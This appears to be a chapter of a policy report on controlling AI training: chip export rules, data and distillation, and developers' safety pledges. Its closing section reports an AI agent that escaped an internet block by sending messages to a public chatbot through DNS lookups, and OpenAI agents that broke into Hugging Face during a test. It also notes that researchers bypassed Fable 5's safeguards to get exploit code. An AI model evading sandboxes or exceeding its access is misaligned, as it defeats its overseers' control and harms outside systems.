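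The controls began on 7 October 2022, when BIS restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. It tightened them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since November 2023, foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies have needed licences too. BIS reaffirmed this requirement in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Policy on sales to China also changed repeatedly. Nvidia had designed the H20 for that market, with a TPP of about 2,400 to stay under the threshold. The US government nevertheless imposed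 a licence requirement on it in April 2025, then allowed sales that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. In December, Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which is about as fast as the H100 and has more memory, in return for 25%. BIS implemented this in January 2026 through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), under which it reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000.

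### The rule on rented computing power

Until November 2026 these controls mostly did not cover rented computing power. BIS had advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore rent chips in a Malaysian data centre that nobody could legally sell to it.

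BIS ended much of this freedom with an interim final rule, a regulation that takes effect before the public has commented on it. BIS (2026) announced the rule on 15 November, describing it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this wording as a sign that the government was split over issuing it. BIS filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

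The central provision requires anyone who supplies an advanced chip or server to get a licence if they know it is going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP, added up over all the chips involved, to companies from listed countries. The listed countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo, of which there are 24, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

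The data centre can be in any foreign country and belong to anyone, including an American firm. But the control applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so it does not seem to cover chips that never leave the United States, such as those a Chinese company rents in a Virginia data centre.

BIS anticipated some obvious ways around the threshold. It adds together "linked data centres", meaning sites that share work over a network as if they were one. WilmerHale's description suggests that it also combines all the listed-country customers at a site, so five Chinese firms renting 200 H100s each would together exceed the limit. The control also covers indirect customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it applies to a data centre whose customer trains models for a Chinese company, or is "providing SI models to a D:5 company" (D:5 is the BIS code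 for the embargoed group). Taken literally, that might include a data centre in Sweden that rents a thousand H100s to a French developer, if the developer sells its finished chatbot to a firm in Shanghai. BIS will have to clarify whether it intends this.

One use is exempt. Chinese companies may rent any amount of computing power for "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or videos for users, as long as the system does nothing else and the supplier reports the arrangement. The exemption spares a large and fairly harmless business, but the same cluster can later be used to train a language model, and BIS would depend on the operator to report the change.

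#### Chips that data centres already have

The control also covers hardware that crossed a border years ago. If a data centre switches its chips from a permitted use to a prohibited one, BIS treats the change as a transfer within the country, which needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that this applies whether or not the current holder took part in the original purchase.

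Data centres that already served listed-country customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition they would be violating. The threat is still credible, because operators that need more chips next year have a reason to comply regardless of how a court might rule on the chips they already have.

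In its commentary on the rule, BIS also declared that an older control had always covered data centres where the main user, with over half of the computing power, was a company from a listed country. It urged anyone who had read the law differently to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such assertions about past deals contestable, and the advice of 2009 and 2014 supports that view.

#### What sellers have to find out

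A chip seller can rarely see who logs in to a foreign data centre, so BIS requires sellers to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone from a listed country owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or is unable to provide it, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

Under the presumption, companies no longer benefit from not asking who their customers are. It also makes enforcement depend on the quality of companies' own paperwork, and a customer that hides its owners well enough from the data centre will also hide them from the seller.

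#### Five more countries, and an end to the Diffusion Rule

Suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for, because BIS sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted from there to China. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies, but the other law firms' summaries do not mention it. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. A US cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor would need.

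BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule at the same time. The repeal removed the tiers of countries and the licence requirement for the weights (the trained parameters) of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most countries outside the embargoed group and a few others can therefore import advanced chips freely again, provided they don't rent too many to Chinese firms.

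BIS reviews applications under the new control case by case. The administration can grant licences generously or hardly at all, and change its practice without asking Congress or any other government. The rule's legal basis is less certain. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale doubts whether existing law supports every part of the rule. A court could strike down the control on installed chips while leaving the licences for new shipments in place.

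### What 12 million TPP can train

The threshold converts into chips by dividing it by the TPP of an H100:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

The Vanguard USA (2026) relays the same figure from the technology site TechCrunch. Assume, as in the earlier worked example, that a training job achieves 40% of the chips' peak rate of 10^15 operations a second. The cluster's speed and the time it needs for a run of 10^24 FLOP are then:

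750 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second

10^24 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 million seconds, or about 39 days

A leading treaty proposal would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and BIS has set its threshold at roughly the same scale. But the American rule restricts only one side. Someone must obtain a licence before a Chinese company can rent more than 750 H100s abroad, while OpenAI, which used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, needs no permission to use more.

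The treaty proposal would cap the total number of operations in a run, whereas BIS limits the computing power available at any one time. A Chinese developer renting exactly 750 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP every 39 days without a licence, or a single run of about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. The developer would need more than two years to match the roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023, and over ten years to reach 10^26. Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly halve all these times, because the chips process such numbers about twice as fast. The control therefore lets developers train useful models but makes frontier training on rented chips impractical, unless they can combine several clusters without BIS treating them as linked.

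| Level in US rules | TPP | In H100s | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled chip | 4,800 per chip | 0.3 | Licence needed for listed countries |
| H200-class sales (January 2026) | Below 21,000 per chip | Below 1.3 | Case-by-case review for China |
| Remote access (November 2026) | Over 12 million in total | 750 | Licence needed in any foreign country |
| Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,680 | No licence needed (never enforced) |

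WilmerHale calls the new threshold notably low because the Diffusion Rule would have let companies ship more than twice as much computing power without a licence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) puts that allowance at 26.9 million TPP. The two limits are only roughly comparable, because the allowance applied to chips delivered to one buyer in a year, while the new threshold applies to computing power that Chinese and other listed companies use, regardless of when the chips arrived.

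American policy as a whole is also odd. The January 2026 decision lets a Chinese firm receive H200s in China if BIS approves the sale, but the firm also needs BIS approval to rent 800 of them in Thailand. One explanation is that the government takes a share of the revenue when Nvidia sells directly and gets nothing when a company in Thailand rents out the chips. Another is that officials disagree about how much computing power China should have, which would fit the split that WilmerHale sees behind the rule.

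### Megaspeed and the limits of enforcement

It is doubtful how well BIS can enforce these controls, and a case involving Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company with Chinese roots, has made the doubts public. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes reports that a businesswoman linked to Megaspeed helped arrange deals for $12 billion worth of Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. The Vanguard USA reports that Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned amid the resulting scandal a few days before BIS issued its rule, though much of what has been reported about the case remains allegation.

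If a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, an assumed round figure, then $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips, or 400 times the new threshold. The case involves both renting chips outside China to Chinese customers, which BIS had long treated as outside its rules, and shipping chips into China without a licence, which was already illegal. The new rule deals with renting, so it gives BIS little extra help against smugglers, except that data centres now have to keep better records of their customers.

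By Epoch AI's median estimate, enough computing power was smuggled into China through 2025 for 880 clusters at the threshold. BIS aims to detect the diversion of a few hundred chips, but Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the number smuggled differ by more than a million.

BIS is small for the job. In fiscal 2025 it had a budget of about $191 million to control exports of everything from machine tools to chemicals, and about a dozen officers abroad to check on foreign buyers. Megaspeed's reported deals alone were worth more than sixty times that budget. This partly explains why BIS wants chip sellers to do the checking and why it leans on other governments. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or by adding companies to its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign buyers. Malaysia's trade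 minister said in the same month that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use.

Export controls can have an effect even when firms find ways around them. China still holds only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and Chinese firms would have had less reason to pay smugglers or rent computing power abroad if they could have bought what they wanted. The evidence supports the claim that the controls have made large-scale computing power scarcer and more expensive in China, but not that they set an upper limit on what a determined Chinese developer can train, particularly one with the state's help.

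### Ten states sign the San Francisco Declaration

The United States has also been recruiting partners. On 15 November, the day BIS announced its rule, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American initiative begun in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and the minerals that go into them, according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*.

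In the full text, which Tulsa Today reprinted, the signatories call the protection of sensitive technologies "a shared endeavor". These include goods, software and knowledge that would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military advantage or undue economic leverage if they acquired them. The text does not name China. Five proposed working groups would cover topics such as supply chain cooperation and the security of AI systems.

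The Declaration is a political commitment. The governments recognise, affirm and declare a "common understanding", but none promises to refuse a particular export, and the text contains no procedure for ratification or for settling disputes. Where it mentions enforcement, it refers to cooperation on "our respective policies", which leaves each state to decide what to control. A signatory could therefore sell chipmaking equipment to China without breaking international law, although the United States would object.

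The ten governments have agreed to jointly deny technology to rivals, but they accept no limit on their own training in return. The leaders of Australia and Singapore have also backed the Finnish and Norwegian call for an international AI agency, so some governments evidently see no conflict between denying technology to rivals and seeking common oversight.

Singapore signed the agreement as a trusted partner on the same day that BIS announced a rule treating it as a diversion risk. Two important suppliers, the Netherlands and Taiwan, are missing from the list. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest chip patterns, and Taiwan is home to TSMC. Both already cooperate with Washington in other ways, but without them the agreement covers less of the supply chain than its title suggests. Its strongest members are probably South Korea, which produces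 most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japan, which supplies essential chemicals and equipment.

*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, a commentary published in Science and Technology Daily on 25 November, responded by accusing the ten of building an "exclusive small circle". It argues that excluding China will raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the participants' own companies of a market, and it objects to a few countries defining AI governance for everyone. The newspaper belongs to China's science ministry, so the commentary is a fair guide to official thinking, though it is not a government statement. The point about lost markets is plausible, and American chipmakers have made it too. The commentary does not say what China would accept in place of the controls.

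### Rare earths and bans on foreign chips

China also controls chokepoints in the chip supply chain. It refines around 90% of the world's rare earths, metals whose many uses include the magnets and lasers in chipmaking machines. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in some chips and optical parts.

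In October 2025 China's commerce ministry went further and borrowed the American method. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value. The ministry would have decided case by case on materials for making advanced chips and for AI research with possible military uses. Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea at the end of that month, and Beijing suspended the new rules for a year. Washington also suspended a rule, issued by BIS on 30 September, that would have extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. That suspension runs from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). A Chinese threat had thus helped to get an American control suspended, although neither government was asking the other to limit its training.

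A rare-earth embargo would work slowly against American AI. It could delay new chips and the machines that make them, but it would not affect the millions of chips already running in American data centres. Chipmakers can also stockpile rare earths, since they use fairly small quantities. Over a few years, other countries could open refineries, at a higher cost. The United States faces a similar limit, because it cannot switch off chips already in China.

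The Chinese government has also restricted what its own companies buy. According to press reports in 2025, Chinese regulators told large internet companies to stop buying some of Nvidia's chips and told state-funded data centres to use domestic ones. In the short run, such bans leave Chinese developers with less computing power, as US export controls do. The aim is to guarantee customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers while their products are still weaker than Nvidia's. If this succeeds, fewer Chinese training runs will depend on hardware that the United States can withhold, or could offer in exchange for China accepting a limit on training.

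## Control of data and of access to models

Developers who cannot get enough chips can partly make up for it with better data, including a rival model's answers. American AI companies claim the freedom to train on copyrighted work, which is a form of refusal. Three other claims are forms of denial: China and the United States both restrict which data may leave the country, American companies forbid rivals to train on their models' output, and in June 2026 the US government claimed the power to decide who may use a finished model.

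### Copyright and the freedom to train

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect what it called the "freedom to learn", meaning American developers' ability to train on copyrighted work without permission. OpenAI argued that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones lost this freedom. Trump argued similarly when he launched his AI Action Plan in July 2025, saying that companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book their models learned from, and that China was not doing so.

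American law has no specific rule on AI training, so courts apply fair use, a doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying depending on its purpose, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge, Vince Chhabria, found for Meta because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He added that unlicensed training would be unlawful in many other cases. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in German song lyrics its models had memorised. In March 2026 the White House told Congress that it considered training on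 copyrighted work lawful but wanted the courts to settle the question.

The argument from competition works only if copyright burdens American developers much more than Chinese ones. Anthropic's settlement was very large for a copyright case, but it came to less than 0.2% of the $965 billion at which investors valued the company in mid-2026 (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). An order to license every work or destroy a model would cost far more. Chinese developers face copyright constraints too. Domestic rules require them to train on lawfully obtained data, and in 2024 a Guangzhou court held an AI service liable for generating images of the Japanese character Ultraman. It is hard to tell from outside how strictly the authorities apply these rules to training.

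However the courts rule, copyright affects what developers train on and what they pay for it, but it doesn't limit the size of a training run. A company that had licensed all its text could carry out a run of 10^27 FLOP, and authors would have no grounds in copyright to object.

### Data that may not leave the country

China's March 2024 rules require companies to pass a government security assessment before sending abroad any "important data", a category that regulators define sector by sector. The same requirement applies to personal information on more than a million people in a year, or sensitive information, such as medical records, on more than 10,000. Companies exporting somewhat smaller amounts can instead use a standard contract or obtain a certificate. Detailed rules for the certificates took effect in January 2026.

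The US Justice Department's bulk data rule, in force since April 2025, restricts transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. For the most sensitive kinds, it covers even small datasets (the genomes of more than 100 people, for instance), and it applies even if the names are removed. In one of the department's examples, a company trains a chatbot on such data and sells access worldwide. The sale counts as a prohibited transfer if the company ought to know that users can get the chatbot to reproduce the data.

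Neither country's rules cover the ordinary web pages, books and code that make up most of a language model's training text. They matter more for specialised models in medicine, biology or driving. Elon Musk told Tesla's investors in January 2025 that China would not let the company send driving video abroad for training, and that the United States would not let it do the training in China. Tesla instead used videos of Chinese streets from the internet, which were presumably a worse substitute.

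### Distillation of American models

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the method legitimate. The dispute is about Chinese companies that distill American models in violation of the owners' terms.

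In the same post, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its chatbot, Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. TechInformed reports that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic told two senators that people linked to Alibaba had collected over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day. A busy programmer might send as many, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to spot.

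Even 28.8 million exchanges are far too few for pretraining, which builds a model's general ability from huge amounts of text. Assuming about 1,000 tokens each, they would come to 29 billion tokens, or about 1.4% of the 2 trillion in the earlier worked example. Their value is in post-training, the later stage that improves how the model handles particular tasks, where much smaller amounts of data are useful. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one of the papers, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples to further train an Alibaba model.

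On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese companies of using distillation to extract abilities from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development, as CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale reflects the companies' demand for the American models' answers and does not measure how much their own models gain from them. The published figures also do not measure distillation's role across China's AI sector, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*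 (2026). A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Distillation is not illegal in itself. American law generally gives no copyright to text without a human author, so developers must rely on their terms of use and on laws against fraud and computer misuse. China's commerce ministry accuses the United States of a double standard. The charge is partly fair, since companies that train on books without permission object when others train on their models' answers without permission. It is much weaker when the objection is to fake accounts and stolen payment cards, which Anthropic says distillation campaigns can involve, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*.

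American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Bessent threatened sanctions and blacklisting that month. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the US government had not blacklisted any Chinese model developer over distillation. China's commerce ministry promises "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acts, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

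### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

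Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. It later emerged that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says every other model it tested could produce the same code, including Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a commercial interest in restoring access to Fable 5. If the results are right, the order denied foreigners an ability that a Chinese company already offered them.

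Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs a licence. According to Just Security, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly about chip exports to China. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

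The letter cited as legal grounds a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither fits the order well. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, while the order covered Canadians and Germans too. More fundamentally, both provisions apply to exports, and it is doubtful that answering a foreigner's question is an export.

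Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology, which normally means handing over something like source code. A user of Fable 5 sees only the model's replies. The government could argue that a user with enough replies can distill the model, so access amounts to release. The essay counters that engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Congress would hardly need the Remote Access Security Act, which is still a bill, if BIS already had power over remote access.

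No court decided the matter. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases.

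Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, Ghaffary and Eastland report. Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). At the government's request, OpenAI first released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the administration had approved. The administration had thus gained a say over domestic releases through an order aimed at foreigners, without a new law.

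The order did not limit training, though its ban on foreign employees would have hampered Anthropic's research if it had lasted. The order showed how fast a government can cut off a model that runs on its developer's servers. Foreign governments and companies that rely on American models learned that they can lose access in an evening. Anthropic objected to the order but wants a law that lets the government block unsafe deployments through a transparent process "grounded in technical facts".

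### Why data is harder to withhold than chips

Data can be copied, unlike chips, so a dataset that leaks once can reach every developer who wants it. Much of the data developers need is already public. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, 150 times what the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needs. Epoch AI expected developers to exhaust this stock between 2026 and 2032.

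As public text runs short, private data should become more valuable, which would strengthen the position of companies that hold it. But developers can have models write new training text. Models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output deteriorate, as Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024, so developers filter the generated text and mix it with human writing.

Reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from its own successful attempts at a task, can also replace data. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that this method raised its R1-Zero model's score on an American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71% without any solutions worked out by humans. The model had already learned from ordinary text, however, and mathematics suits the method because a program can check the answers. The method is harder to apply to legal advice or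 diplomacy.

Each attempt a model makes at a task during training uses computing power, so developers who train models more through such attempts and less on existing text are replacing data with compute. A government that withholds data therefore makes its rivals more dependent on chips, which it can control better than data.

### What companies can still withhold

Some data is slow and expensive to replace. AI companies pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write difficult tasks and mark models' attempts at them, and they keep the results private. When Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, a large supplier of such work, in June 2025, Google and OpenAI moved to stop using it, evidently because they did not want a rival to learn what they were training on. But they could find other suppliers, so Scale AI was not a chokepoint the way TSMC is.

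Companies can also make their models' answers harder to collect. Zhou describes a feature that Anthropic introduced in October 2026 to stop users from altering the conversation history to extract the model's reasoning. There is some evidence that such measures work. Z.AI, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but missed the date partly because of safeguards against distillation, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI then hoped to release it by the end of the year, but the source said the new rule on rented computing power could delay it until early 2027 or later. If this account is right, the safeguards helped delay the release by perhaps a month, and the rule may delay it by several more.

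Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, expects a similar pattern. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), he said that efforts to stop distillation would affect some Chinese companies sooner, because they disrupt the post-training of intermediate releases, while limits on remote computing would greatly affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. Moonshot denies that any of the improvements in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

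A company that sells access to a model must give its customers useful answers, and someone who wants to train another model on those answers can pose as a customer. The company can protect its best model from this completely only by not offering it to the public, which means giving up the revenue.

### What a treaty could require

A treaty could oblige developers to disclose their training data, as the EU's AI Act already does in part. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content on a standard template. They name the main public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text, and say whether they used other models' output. But they give the amount of text only as less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the middle range corresponds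 to between 6 × 10^20 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, so the summary would not show whether the run had stayed under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would need the figure for training compute, which the AI Act makes developers document separately for regulators.

Parties could instead cap the size of datasets, but developers could compensate by building larger models or training on the same text several times. Inspectors would also have little to check the declared size against.

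Bans on particular datasets would limit what models can do rather than how large they become. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere tested the idea by removing text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept their general abilities and still had little knowledge of the subject after 10,000 steps of further training on such text, though they could use dangerous information that somebody supplied in a question. The United States and China could both accept such a ban without giving up much, since neither wants amateurs to make pathogens. The ban would be hard to enforce, because a few thousand scientific papers are easy to hide in trillions of tokens of training data.

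A duty to protect model weights would not reduce anyone's training either, but a cap would be much less effective without one. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of the 100-billion-parameter model take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief who copies them gets the result of 1.2 × 10^24 operations without performing any, and can train the model further with a fraction of that number of operations. China might find this duty harder to accept than the United States would, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models. CNN attributes these models' growing popularity partly to users' freedom to customise them. If the duty covered frontier models, those companies would have to stop publishing the weights of their strongest ones.

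Distillation leaves another gap in a compute cap. The formula counts the operations that train the student model but not those that trained its teacher, so a developer could stay under the cap and still acquire part of the ability of a model trained far above it. No such teacher would exist if every developer had kept to the same cap from the start, but models trained before the treaty would remain, and negotiators would have to decide whether companies could keep selling access to them.

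## When developers restrain themselves, and on what conditions

Developers face no legal cap on their training runs, so they decide for themselves when to stop. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their training because of safety concerns. By then Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to stop whenever its safeguards fell behind its models.

### Anthropic's pledge before and after February 2026

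Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes the company's original statement that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company cannot keep up with the necessary safety procedures. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

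Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in effect since 24 February, replaced that pledge with commitments that depend on what competitors do. The commitment closest to the old pledge applies when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and "will delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this", but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

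If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained the risk, it also promises to delay until its own protections are at least as good. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. On this reasoning, it makes sense for a developer to stop when no other can overtake it, or when all the others are equally careful.

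Anthropic has not promised to delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, a situation that is both dangerous and quite likely. Epoch AI estimates that four developers have fairly similar amounts of computing power, so it would be hard for any of them to be sure of a significant lead.

The promises to delay also start late. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) counts a model as highly capable if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automated research doubles the pace of AI progress. For example, if compute and the efficiency of algorithms each normally grow threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the pace would make it 81-fold (9 × 9).

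Anthropic added in April 2026 that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too, and called the addition mostly a clarification. This wording still allows the company to decide against a pause.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, treats Anthropic's rewrite of the policy as a matter of trust, because the company abandoned a commitment not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic seems to have stayed within the policy's terms, since it had always reserved the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. Still, the episode shows that an unconditional pledge gives little protection when the company that made it can rewrite it. Anthropic's board must approve changes and consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose directors,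 but it does not need the Trust's consent.

Other developers have similar escape clauses. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of some protections may depend on whether other developers adopt them.

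### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives two reasons for slowing down: this incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

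For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, until 28 August according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), while smaller runs continued. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that many other jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure environments, which OpenAI said caused significant costs and delays. OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", a decision that PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted with Meta's acceleration.

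A broader pause followed in September and lasted 11 days. On 20 September an agent in a training run was trying to identify the writer of a blog post. OpenAI had blocked its access to the live internet, but the environment could still look up web addresses through the Domain Name System (DNS). The agent used these lookups to pass messages to a public chatbot. After the chatbot correctly answered a test question about the capital of France, the agent sent it 18 more questions, most of which contained clues from the task.

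OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would not restart until it had "validated that the gap is resolved" and carried out further attacks on its own defences, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

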